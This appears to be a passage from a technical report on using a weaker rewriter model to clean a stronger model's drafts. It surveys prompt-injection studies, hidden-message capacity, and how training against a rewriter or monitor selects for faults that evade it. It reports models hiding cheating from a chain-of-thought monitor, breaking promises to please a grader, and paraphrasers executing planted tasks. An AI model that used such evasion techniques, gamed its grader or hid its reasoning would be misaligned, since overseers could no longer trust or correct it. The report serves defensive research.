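Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, and defences do much worse against attackers who adapt to them than their designers first reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed this for 12 defences, and the designers of most of them had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Datta and colleagues designed some attacks specifically to evade SONAR, and none succeeded more than 2.4% of the time, but they were testing their own system.

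### When the paraphraser is the target

Paraphrasing is the method closest to a rewriter, and the evidence for it is mixed. The strongest result comes from Pai, who in June 2026 had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite professional documents in neutral language before a model used them. The documents contained false conclusions rather than direct commands. Paraphrasing cut the attack rate from 21.1% to 3.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 22.2% to 10.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 14.4% to 4.4% for Haiku itself.

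Task completion also rose for all three models, from 72% to 78% in Gemini's case. Pai suggests that paraphrasing removes the authoritative tone these passages rely on. The experiments by Ye and colleagues support this. When they rephrased planted text so that it made the same argument but no longer sounded like a trusted source, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Some of the false conclusions survived because they looked like legitimate ones. In Pai's experiment, 64.5% of successful attacks produced an answer with the same structure as an honest conclusion. Financial documents were the hardest to protect, probably because honest financial writing already sounds authoritative. The documents were synthetic, and each result is based on 90 trials.

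Nguyen and colleagues had much less success. They used each agent's own model to rewrite all the text the agent was about to process, with instructions to remove commands but preserve code, file paths and numbers. On their difficult tasks, attack success fell by an average of only 16.3 percentage points, and it rose slightly for two of the five models. The attacks and tasks differed from Pai's, so the choice of paraphraser may not explain the difference in results. But a model that would follow a planted instruction as an agent may well follow it as a paraphraser too.

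A language model that cleans text for another model has to read the planted instructions before it can remove them, so it is exposed to them too. Datta and colleagues examined their paraphraser's outputs and found that it had carried out the planted task itself in 82.7% of cases. The main model then received the result instead of the instruction, so its answer could look safe.

They note that this might be acceptable if the paraphraser has no tools that could do damage. Isolating any rewriter from tools and secrets is a useful precaution. But in a rewriting pipeline, no other model stands between the paraphraser and the user, so if the paraphraser carries out an instruction, the user reads the result. A low attack rate for a downstream model therefore doesn't show that the paraphraser resisted the instruction. The same caution applies to Pai's figures.

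Another paraphraser placed in front of the rewriter could also follow planted instructions, so adding one helps only if the two fail on different texts. If each followed planted instructions 20% of the time, independently of the other, both would fail 4% of the time. If they failed on the same texts, the rate would stay at 20%.

An operator can at least test whether the rewriter removes instructions. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a system called Soft Instruction Control, which adds a known, harmless instruction to every text before a rewriter removes instructions from it. If the known instruction is still there afterwards, the system treats this as a failure and stops. Otherwise, a separate detector inspects the rewritten text. The test takes little compute, but a rewriter could remove the known instruction and keep another, so passing it is only weak evidence that all instructions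 were removed.

Checks that don't use a language model avoid the circularity. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary code inspected each answer before delivery and let no secrets leak in 15,000 attacks. This method works when the operator knows exactly what must not appear. It can't detect whether a rewriter kept a false medical claim because text in the draft led it to.

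### From planted text to whole drafts

In most prompt injection tests, an outsider has added text to otherwise honest material. An adversarial generator writes the whole draft, so several defences can no longer rely on the rest of the text being honest.

In the SONAR example above, one suspicious sentence stood out against nine ordinary ones. If five of the ten sentences had the suspicious values, each would score 2, below the threshold of 3. SONAR's other steps might still catch them, but a method that looks for out-of-place sentences needs honest text for comparison, and a draft with a consistent purpose may not contain any.

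Attacks in these benchmarks also have a different aim. They usually try to make a model do an unrelated task, which a tester can easily notice. A generator trying to get something past a rewriter would only need the rewriter to edit slightly less than it should. Aligner already makes the fewest changes to drafts that look acceptable, so an operator might see nothing unusual in the output. Attack rates from the benchmarks therefore can't be used to estimate the risk in this case.

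The experiments on judges are closer to the rewriter's situation, because the attacker controls the entire answer being judged. They suggest that false context is a serious risk for a rewriter too. But unlike a fooled judge, which gives one wrong verdict, a rewriter might accept a false claim in one paragraph and still correct the next. None of these studies measured how often a generator can steer its own rewriter.

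Defenders also have some advantages over the builders of agents. The rewriter's task is narrow, so they can train it to ignore every instruction in a draft. And if the upstream model never sees the rewritten text, it can't use that text to adjust its next attempt within the conversation, whereas an outside attacker with access to the product could.

Results on outside attackers apply directly when an honest generator has read hostile text. The generator may copy a planted instruction from a web page into its draft. If the rewriter receives the agent's full working record, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the instruction can reach the rewriter even when the generator has ignored it. The operator then has to protect the rewriter from everything the agent has read, as well as from what it wrote.

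## Training the generator on rewritten output

If the developer scores answers after the rewrite, ordinary reinforcement learning can turn a generator that merely makes mistakes into one that training has selected for producing drafts that tend to get past the rewriter.

### Selection through the rewriter

During reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader sees only rewritten answers, a fault that the rewriter removes doesn't lower the generator's score. A draft full of insults can score as well as a polite one once the rewriter has deleted the insults, so training doesn't make the drafts more polite.

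Faults that survive can spread if the grader likes them. Suppose a generator sometimes overstates how certain its advice is, and the grader prefers confident answers. The generator phrases these overstatements in two ways, A and B, and uses them equally often. The rewriter leaves A in place 10% of the time and B 60% of the time. If the developer trains the generator on the overstatements that survive, in the proportions in which they survive, B's new share is

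(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

A second round raises it to 97%. The share of overstatements that get past the rewriter also rises, from 35% to 53% and then to 59%, although the rewriter has not changed.

Each round in the example multiplies the odds of B against A by six, but real training usually moves in smaller steps. If each round multiplied the odds by only 1.01, it would take about 300 rounds for B to go from 50% to 95%, and a long training run can include that many.

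Biologists have a general formula for this kind of change, the Price equation, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it also applies to language models. Let s be 1 if a draft has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the draft's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals the covariance of the two:

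ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

In the example, ω is 0.6/0.35 ≈ 1.71 for B and 0.1/0.35 ≈ 0.29 for A. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.71 − 0.5 ≈ 0.36, which takes B from 50% to 86%. The formula applies regardless of why a trait goes along with high scores, so a trait can spread because it tends to occur in good answers, even if it has no effect on the grader's scores.

Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The Price equation closely tracked the change. It also implies that training of this kind can't amplify a trait that none of the model's answers have.

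Developers can sometimes predict the outcome before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar equation, borrowed from population genetics, that predicts the change in a behaviour from how common it is at the start and how much better it scores than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation predicted whether training would make a misbehaviour more or less common under different rewards.

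The result depends on the grader as well as the rewriter. If the grader penalized every overstatement that reached it, B would become rarer, because B gets past the rewriter more often than A. The generator might then switch to A, which the rewriter usually removes, or stop overstating altogether. The faults most likely to spread are therefore those that the rewriter misses and the grader rewards. A rewriter and a grader built from the same model may well miss the same faults.

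### Which text gets the credit

Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that when a supervisor may replace an agent's actions, the effect on learning depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that simply searches for the highest total reward learns to work around the supervisor. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, ignores the supervisor because it credits the reward to the action that took place, not the one the agent chose.

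In one of Langlois and Everitt's simulations, an agent could exploit a flaw in its reward, but a supervisor stopped it if it also did so in a practice run. The reward-maximising agent learned to behave well in practice and exploit the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor kept stopping it. Langlois and Everitt considered this arguably the better outcome, despite the lower reward, because it made the flaw obvious. They also mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce actions that fooled a trained filter.

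These were small simulated worlds, and today's language models are trained differently. But their training usually adjusts the probability of the text the model itself wrote, so if the rewritten version is scored, that score is applied to the draft. This is closer to the reward-maximising case than to Q-learning.

### Training against a monitor

The closest experiments with language models used a monitor in training instead of a rewriter. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that if the reward depends on the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving.

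In an extreme example from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that passed visible tests while avoiding detection by a monitor of its reasoning. They deliberately chose a version from this run that often cheated and hid it. It cheated on 86% of problems, writing programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor caught only 1.4% of these cases and raised false alarms on 2.9% of the honest solutions, so an alarm was weak evidence that a solution was honest.

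They then partly repaired the model without using the monitor. The new training rewarded reasoning that made the final output easier to predict, and penalised the model if the same reasoning began to lead to different outputs. That penalty discouraged the model from inventing a private code. Cheating fell to 27%, and the monitor caught 37% of what remained, with false alarms at 3.9%.

A monitor can lower the score of a bad draft, so the model can gain by behaving better or by hiding its bad behavior. If a rewriter silently fixes the draft instead, the draft's problems don't lower the score, so the model has less to gain from behaving better and may also have less to gain from hiding. Neither Baker and colleagues' warning nor the Qwen experiment involved a rewriter, so neither shows which effect is stronger.

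### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also learn a more general strategy than using a phrasing that works: finding out what its grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measured this in OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

It is hard to tell whether a model is doing what its developer wants or what its grader wants, because its behavior is the same whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each version of o3, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

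A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. On 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. OpenAI separately found that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as this kind of training went on.

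Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, but they did not test a rewriter. Their results don't show that a model would work out what a rewriter changes or write drafts to suit it. The results make both more plausible when the reward is assigned after the rewrite, since a model that tracks what earns a reward would then benefit from predicting the edits.

### Reusing corrected answers

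A developer can also train the generator on the rewriter's corrections. Ji and colleagues propose this for Aligner, pairing each draft with its corrected version and training the generator to prefer the correction. Because the correction is based on the generator's own draft, it should be closer to what the generator would write than an answer from an older dataset is.

When Alpaca2-7B was trained on rewritten output for three rounds, its safety improved and its helpfulness rose in every round. The usual training with human preference data also made the model more helpful, but left its answers unsafe.

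Here training does penalize the generator for faults that the rewriter removes, because they appear only in the rejected version. But a fault that the rewriter misses appears in both versions, so the comparison doesn't discourage it.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that 10% of drafts contain overstatement A, another 10% contain B, and the generator learns to reproduce the corrected answers exactly. After one round, 1% of its drafts contain A and 6% contain B. After two, 0.1% contain A and 3.6% contain B. B's share of the remaining overstatements again rises to 86% and then 97%, but the proportion of drafts containing either overstatement falls from 20% to 3.7%.

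This is good for users but may confuse the operator. The rewriter caught 65% of the overstatements at first but catches only 41% after two rounds, because the ones that were easy to catch are gone. The operator might conclude from the lower catch rate that the rewriter has become worse, or from the falling number of corrections alone that the generator has no faults left.

### Subliminal learning

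The generator may learn more from corrected answers than their content. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model (the student) can pick up a trait from another model (the teacher) by training on the teacher's text, even when that text seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Number sequences from misaligned teachers also passed on misalignment, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

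Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to each parameter, so that the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

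δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying by Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the first step of training, and only while the teacher stays close to the shared starting point. The theorem also fails if the student starts as a different model, because the student's J then differs from the teacher's, so the product is no longer a square and could be zero or negative.

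The transfer mostly fails between different base models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the trait to a single direction in the model's activations. The student learns this direction from the teacher's text. Different models represent the same idea in different directions. Pushing OLMo's activations along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

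Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only when they trained a small set of added parameters, not when they trained the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) takes its title from the same idea, since LoRA is the usual method of training with added parameters. Developers who retrain whole models may therefore face less risk.

This is fairly reassuring for a rewriting pipeline if the rewriter and the generator have different base models. It is less reassuring for designs like Campbell and colleagues', in which the correctors are small sets of parameters added to the generator itself. If a developer trained such a generator on its correctors' answers, the teacher and student would share a base model.

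### Does paraphrasing stop the transfer?

Paraphrasing might remove the signal by replacing the wording that carries it. Published results seem to conflict on whether it does, but they come from tests of different things.

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that transfer weakened when the student trained on paraphrased prompts. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) also paraphrased the prompts, using teachers that solved school mathematics problems, but found that the trait still transferred in many cases. Gisler and colleagues instead had the biased teacher do the paraphrasing. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trait could persist even after another model had paraphrased every sample.

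| Test | What someone paraphrased | Who wrote the final answers | Did the trait pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrodi and colleagues | The prompts | The biased teacher | Less than before |
| Yanagisawa and colleagues | The prompts | The biased teacher | Yes, in many cases |
| Gisler and colleagues | Neutral sentences | The biased teacher | Yes, for four of five animals |
| Draganov and colleagues | Every sample | Another model | Yes |

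Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal and asked it to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals. They discarded any paraphrases that another model judged to have changed the meaning, then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. Compared with a student trained on an unbiased teacher's paraphrases, it chose the teacher's favorite animal more often, by 19 percentage points for dolphins, 11 for eagles, and only 2 to 3 for wolves and elephants. The effect for owls was unclear. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the paraphrases still made the student choose dolphins 18 points more often.

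In three of the four tests, the biased model wrote the text that the student learned to produce. Paraphrasing the prompts doesn't change that text, but it can still weaken the transfer, perhaps because a trait shows up only when the test prompts share some context with the training prompts. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites evidence for this. The paper also found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tried, so the effect is not limited to numbers.

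The result of Draganov and colleagues is the exception, perhaps because the meaning of the texts carried the trait. Gisler and colleagues note that in earlier work by the same group, traces of the trait remained in what the texts said even after filtering. A faithful paraphraser would preserve those traces.

None of these tests covers the case of most interest to a defender, in which an unbiased and unrelated model rewrites answers whose meaning contains no trace of the trait. The theory suggests that little of the trait would get through. But in a rewriting pipeline, the rewriter writes the final text, so its traits should concern a developer at least as much as the generator's.

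Training on text alone may also limit what a student model learns from its teacher. In one task in *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned some of the teacher's numerical skill when it could copy the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. A student that saw only the teacher's finished text did no better than always guessing the average.

Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success changing the training than changing the text. They penalised the students for departing from their original behaviour, strongly at first and then less and less. Averaged over five models, the students' probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 without the penalty. The students still gained 22 points in mathematics, compared with 23 without it.

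### What to score, and with which rewriter

The simplest way to stop selection through the rewriter is to score the raw draft. Every fault the grader detects then lowers the generator's score, whether or not the rewriter would have removed it. But the grader also penalizes rough wording that the rewriter would have fixed easily, so some of the generator's training goes toward learning to polish its wording. The generator can also still learn to exploit faults the grader misses. The score should cover only the answer, since grading the chain of thought would bring back the problem that Baker and colleagues found. Even this doesn't fully protect the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that training on outputs can change the chain of thought too.

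Keeping the rewriter out of training altogether is a stricter rule. The developer trains the generator, freezes it, and only then adds the rewriter, as Roger and Greenblatt assumed. Later training must not use rewritten answers or data based on them. This excludes users' ratings of released answers, because users rate the rewritten text, and old conversations that a developer might otherwise use to train the next model.

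Companies can break a rule like this by accident. OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought, but a new automated check found that OpenAI had graded them in some of the training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic exposed the chains of thought of three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes. OpenAI found no clear damage, and Redwood Research mostly agreed, but said even very weak pressure might matter in a training run of this size. A developer who wants to keep the rewriter out of training needs a similar check on where the training data and scores come from.

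The developer could also train with one rewriter and deploy another. How much this helps depends on whether the two rewriters miss the same phrasings. After two rounds of the original example, 97% of the generator's overstatements are in phrasing B, and the training rewriter lets 59% of all overstatements through. A new rewriter with the same weakness would do no better. The share let through would fall to 35% with a rewriter that missed 35% of overstatements in each phrasing, and to 11% with one that had the opposite weakness.

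There is no direct evidence on changing rewriters, but *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related result about judges. A judge's preference passed to a student through the judge's scores alone. Judges built on another model attached the same preference to different pieces of text, and the experiment detected no transfer from them. This is a reason to choose a replacement rewriter with a different base model, though the experiment tested hidden preferences, not missed faults.

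A developer who still wants to score rewritten answers can estimate the effect before training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) predicts how a change in the reward will affect features of a model's text, using only samples from the model and scores from the old and new reward models. The same approach should work for a rewriter if the developer scores a batch of drafts with and without the rewrite. If a fault correlates with higher scores only after the rewrite, training would probably make it more common. However, the developer can check only for faults it can already recognise in a draft, which may not include those that both the rewriter and the grader miss.

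## Designing and testing a robust rewriter

A developer who keeps the rewriter out of the generator's training still has to decide what the rewriter does with each draft. Most of the choices below make it harder for a bad draft to get through, but nearly all of them make good answers slower, plainer or more expensive.

### Deciding what has to survive

A rewriter told to "keep the meaning" will keep anything that might matter, including choices that carry a signal. The operator can instead list what the user needs from each kind of answer. This amounts to setting the minimal requisite fidelity, a concept Fisk and colleagues defined for network traffic. For a recipe, the list might contain the ingredients, quantities, steps and safety warnings. The rewriter can then drop a story about the cook's grandmother because it isn't on the list.

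The list may leave out something important, and a very short list can make the system useless. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested both extremes on an agent that fixes software bugs. Strangers write the bug reports, so a report may contain planted instructions. An ordinary agent that read the full reports fixed 61% of the bugs but obeyed planted instructions 97% of the time. Hu and colleagues then split the agent in two, with one half reading the reports and the other changing the code. When nothing could pass between the halves, the planted instructions never worked, but the agent fixed no bugs.

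As a compromise, the reading half could send a hint of up to 100 characters at each step. The agent then fixed 62.5% of the bugs and followed none of the planted instructions in the standard test, but cost about twice as much to run. In a smaller test, longer hints made the agent more useful but easier to attack.

The limit works because persuading a strong model to abandon its task takes a fairly long text. It restricts hidden messages much less, since 100 characters, each chosen from 95 printable characters, could in principle carry up to 657 bits.

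### Extracting the content and writing afresh

A rewriter that edits the draft leaves whatever looks fine unchanged. In the two-step alternative, an extractor reads the draft and fills in a list of claims, quantities and conditions. A writer then produces the answer from the user's question and the list, without seeing the draft.

Reducing the draft to a list of claims prevents its tone, layout and stray remarks from reaching the user. For example, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to begin its answers with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for an election year that the model needed for the next step of its reasoning. A similar choice among 18 openings could send about 4 bits to an outside reader. An editor would have no reason to change such a bland sentence, but a list of claims would omit it.

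Security engineers treat files similarly. *AC-4(24) Internal Normalized Format*, a control from the US standards agency NIST reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires systems to convert incoming data into a standard internal form and then regenerate the data from it. According to the GCSB's *Data Import and Export*, part of New Zealand's government security manual, converting a file to another format can destroy most malicious active content. But conversion doesn't remove false statements, because they aren't active content.

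The main drawback is lost nuance. Passing a claim through a list can easily turn "may help some patients" into "helps patients". Roger and Greenblatt also expect paraphrasing to do worse where the exact wording matters, as in poetry. At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the response time, and a second step would add more.

The extractor also still reads the raw draft, so a draft can steer it. If the list allows free text, the extractor can pass an instruction or hidden message to the writer. Standard formats and examples leave less room for this. For instance, the software could alphabetize points whose order doesn't matter, which removes most of the 6.9 bits that the order of five points can carry. The operator could also require the best-known example of an idea. Roger and Greenblatt suggest the first one on the idea's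 Wikipedia page. This makes answers more predictable, and a user with an unusual problem may get a less suitable example.

### A triage answer in 5 bits

Suppose a clinic uses a strong model, the generator, to read patients' messages and decide how soon each patient needs care and from which department. The generator can write text of any length. The rewriter reduces it to a form with two entries, one of 4 urgency levels and one of 8 departments. Ordinary software checks that both entries are on the lists and prints the fixed sentence for that combination, such as "Please come to the heart clinic today."

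There are 4 × 8 = 32 possible forms, so each form can carry at most

log₂(32) = 5 bits

This limit holds whatever the generator writes, even if text in the draft takes complete control of the rewriter, because the software accepts only the 32 combinations.

The count of possible outcomes has to include everything the recipient can observe. If the software sends unclear cases to a nurse and the patient can tell, there are 33 outcomes and the limit rises to 5.04 bits per form. Variable delays would raise it further. A thousand forms a day could carry 5,000 bits.

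Five bits is more than the roughly 2 bits that usually survived paraphrasing in Roger and Greenblatt's experiments, but they measured only the schemes they tried, whereas 5 bits is the upper limit for any possible scheme. The form also makes it hard to send a message without giving wrong answers. If each patient has one right combination, a generator that used all 5 bits for a random message would be right for about one in 32 patients, and the clinic would soon notice. In borderline cases, where two urgency levels are equally defensible, the generator can send one bit by choosing between them without reducing accuracy.

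The 5 bits can still be wrong or harmful, because capacity measures how many different messages are possible, not how much depends on them. A form marked "Routine, skin clinic" is valid even if the patient is having a heart attack. The urgency field carries only 2 bits, but a wrong value there can kill someone.

The clinic therefore needs other checks on whether the form is right. A fixed rule could assign the highest urgency whenever the patient's own message mentions certain symptoms. A second model that has not seen the draft could be allowed to raise the urgency but not lower it. Both checks would send more people to the emergency department unnecessarily. The patient also loses everything the strong model wrote about what the problem might be and what to do while waiting.

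*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published design. One model reads the untrusted text and can pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can express a new instruction. In the paper's shopping example, this model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The shopping agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews. In all three of the paper's case studies, the success rate of planted instructions fell to zero.

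Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading values from the attacks they consider, so a dishonest review can still earn a 10. Their restrictions also stop instructions more reliably than hidden messages. For a bug report, the reading model passes on a file number, a first line and a last line. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, those three numbers can carry about 29 bits, or more if the report points to several places. An operator worried about hidden messages has to count the possible values as well as restrict their type.

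### Tools, randomness and difficult drafts

If a draft manages to steer the rewriter, the damage depends on what the rewriter can access. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites a rule from web browser design that a component may combine at most two of untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. A rewriter always reads untrusted data, and its implementation counts as unsafe because nobody can fully verify a language model, so by this rule it should have no privileges. That means no tools, no passwords, no private data beyond what the answer needs, and no memory. With memory, one bad draft could affect the rewriting of every later one.

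A rewriter that can't look anything up will miss more factual errors. Ordinary software could partly fix this by fetching trusted reference material, such as a table of standard doses, and adding it to the rewriter's prompt. The software should choose the material based on the user's question rather than the draft, because the generator controls the draft.

Randomness makes the rewriter's output harder to predict. If a rewriter always turns the same draft into the same answer, a generator that has learned the pattern can choose the exact wording that is released. Roger and Greenblatt sampled their paraphrasers at temperature 1, so each word was drawn according to the model's probabilities instead of always being the most likely one.

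A little randomness removes less than one might expect. If the rewriter reverses a yes-or-no choice 10% of the time, the choice still carries

1 − 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) − 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits

A choice that doesn't matter to the user can carry a hidden message unless the rewriter ignores the draft's choice and picks at random, with equal odds for each option. This may be why Dimgba and Williams saw no clear benefit from adding randomness to their rewriter's word choices. The rewriter should therefore randomise completely, but only where the choice doesn't matter to the user. The drawback is that two users with the same question get different answers, and engineers have more trouble reproducing a fault.

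The rewriter won't understand some drafts. Copying them lets harm through and guessing at their meaning introduces errors, so the system should hold them for a person or a stronger check. Similarly, an Australian government rule for manual data imports, which myctrl.tools reproduces as *ISM-1778*, requires data that fails the security checks to stay in quarantine until someone reviews it and decides whether to release it.

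A weak model often doesn't know that it has misunderstood something, so its own doubts are not enough to decide which drafts to hold for review. Software can also hold a draft when a required field is empty or when two separate extractions disagree. If a service holds 2% of 10,000 answers a day and each takes five minutes to review, review takes about 17 hours of work a day. The reviewer also reads the raw draft and is exposed to everything in it that might persuade them.

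Developers can reduce the number of such drafts by training the generator to write more clearly. Anwar and colleagues describe tandem training (West and colleagues, 2025), in which a frozen weaker model writes some of the words while the stronger model learns, so the stronger model has to reason in a way the weaker one can continue. The stronger model's performance fell but remained above the weaker model's. But if the weaker model were the deployed rewriter, this training might also teach the generator what that rewriter tends to miss.

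### A paraphraser trained to expose a code

All of these measures try to discard hidden content. Anwar and colleagues also tried to translate it into plain language. They used the coin-flip model that had learned two codewords for each side of the coin, and trained a paraphraser to rewrite its reasoning so that a model that hadn't learned the codewords could use it too.

Training scored each paraphrase by how well two models then answered the question. One model knew the code, and the outsider reasoned in plain language. Take a question that neither model could answer without the text:

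- If the paraphrase kept the codewords, only the first model could answer, and the paraphraser lost a point.
- If it deleted the information, neither model could answer, and the paraphraser lost a point for making the text less useful to the first model.
- If it replaced the codewords with "heads" and "tails", both could answer, and the paraphraser lost nothing.

The table shows how much the text raised each model's accuracy, with the normalised steganographic gap between them.

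| Paraphraser | Gain for the model with the code | Gain for the outsider | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 points | 3.5 points | 0.93 |
| Trained only to keep the text useful | 51 points | 4.5 points | 0.91 |
| Trained to close the gap as well | 51 points | 48 points | 0.06 |

The middle row rules out training in general as the explanation. The paraphraser that had no reward for closing the gap mostly copied the codewords. The paraphraser with that reward made nearly all the hidden information readable without making the text less useful.

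The task was very easy, though, and each line of the reasoning stated in plain words whether the coin had landed on the same side as before. Training also required the correct answers and a cooperative model that already knew the code. The paraphraser and the generator started from the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weak paraphraser could translate a stronger model's code.

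A translated message also still reaches its recipient. If an accomplice is waiting for the word "heads", the trained paraphraser's output will contain it. The method is therefore most useful when a monitor or a person reads the paraphrase before release and can act on what it reveals.

### Whether to use the generator's model family

A rewriter may understand a generator's drafts better if both models come from the same family. In the cipher experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the normalised gap after training on 5,000 examples was 0.10 with GPT-4.1 as the outside reader and 0.65 with GPT-5. But the GPT-5 models often returned nothing, so the difference is weak evidence that models from the same family understand each other better.

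The arguments against using a rewriter related to the generator are stronger. Such a rewriter may preserve hidden signals and share the generator's factual mistakes. It may also pass its own traits to the generator if a developer trains the generator on the rewritten answers.

An operator could have a related model read the draft and return only a flag, "suspicious" or "not suspicious", while an unrelated model writes the text that the user sees. The flag can carry at most one bit, so the related model has little opportunity to pass on a signal. The operator would have to pay to run another model on every answer. Nobody has yet tested whether the combination works better than a single rewriter.

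### A test plan

The operator should run these tests on the exact combination of models and prompts that users will get, and repeat them whenever any part changes.

| What to test | How | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining capacity | Hide known random messages in the wording and meaning of drafts, and count the bits that a decoder recovers after the rewrite | More bits than the operator has decided to tolerate |
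| Task quality | Score the draft, the rewrite and the weak model's own answer to the same question | The rewrite is no better than the weak model's own answer |
| Obedience to injected text | Rewrite the same faulty drafts with and without text meant to steer the rewriter | Faults survive more often with the steering text |
| Unfamiliar drafts | Use drafts from other generators and in other styles, languages and lengths | One kind does much worse than the average |
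| Outputs not covered | Put a harmless marker in every kind of output, then switch the rewriter off | A marker gets out without passing through the rewriter |

A capacity test gives only a lower bound, because a generator may know a better scheme than the testers do. It also helps to distinguish a message the rewriter removed from one that became unreadable because the rewriter damaged the whole text. Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring the steganographic gap before and after the rewrite, since general damage should hurt both the reader who can decode the message and the one who can't. With their aggressive paraphraser, the gap for one formatting code fell from 34 percentage points to 8. For one code carried by the text's meaning, the gap went from 28 to 30, so the paraphraser had not removed that code.

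For task quality, let S be the score of the strong model's drafts, W the score of the weak model answering alone and R the score of the rewrites. The share of the strong model's advantage that survives is

(R − W) / (S − W)

If S is 90%, W is 60% and R is 84%, the share is 0.8. If the share is zero or below, the operator would do better to let the weak model answer alone, which would be cheaper and would keep any information from the strong model out of the answers. The score should be calculated separately for each kind of question, because a good average can hide damage to one kind, as it did for the loan applications in Anwar and colleagues' work.

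The injection test uses pairs because slightly lighter editing is hard to notice in a single rewrite.

A model that does well on familiar drafts can fail on unfamiliar ones. In the loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to make decisions from short summaries with bullet points. When it received long, analytical summaries, it approved applications regardless of the finances and was right only 48% of the time. Having it restate each summary in its own style before deciding raised its accuracy to 65%, close to the roughly 70% that the financial details allowed. Another set of summaries raised invented concerns, such as a missing credit history. Restating these didn't help because the problem was their content rather than their style.

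Anwar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any finite list of tasks the tester chooses will miss some hidden message, because that message shows no gap on any of those tasks. However, adding tests never lets more messages through, and it is usually worth adding one for each specific harm the operator fears.

### Zero failures in N trials

Suppose the rewriter handles every one of N test drafts correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

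(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

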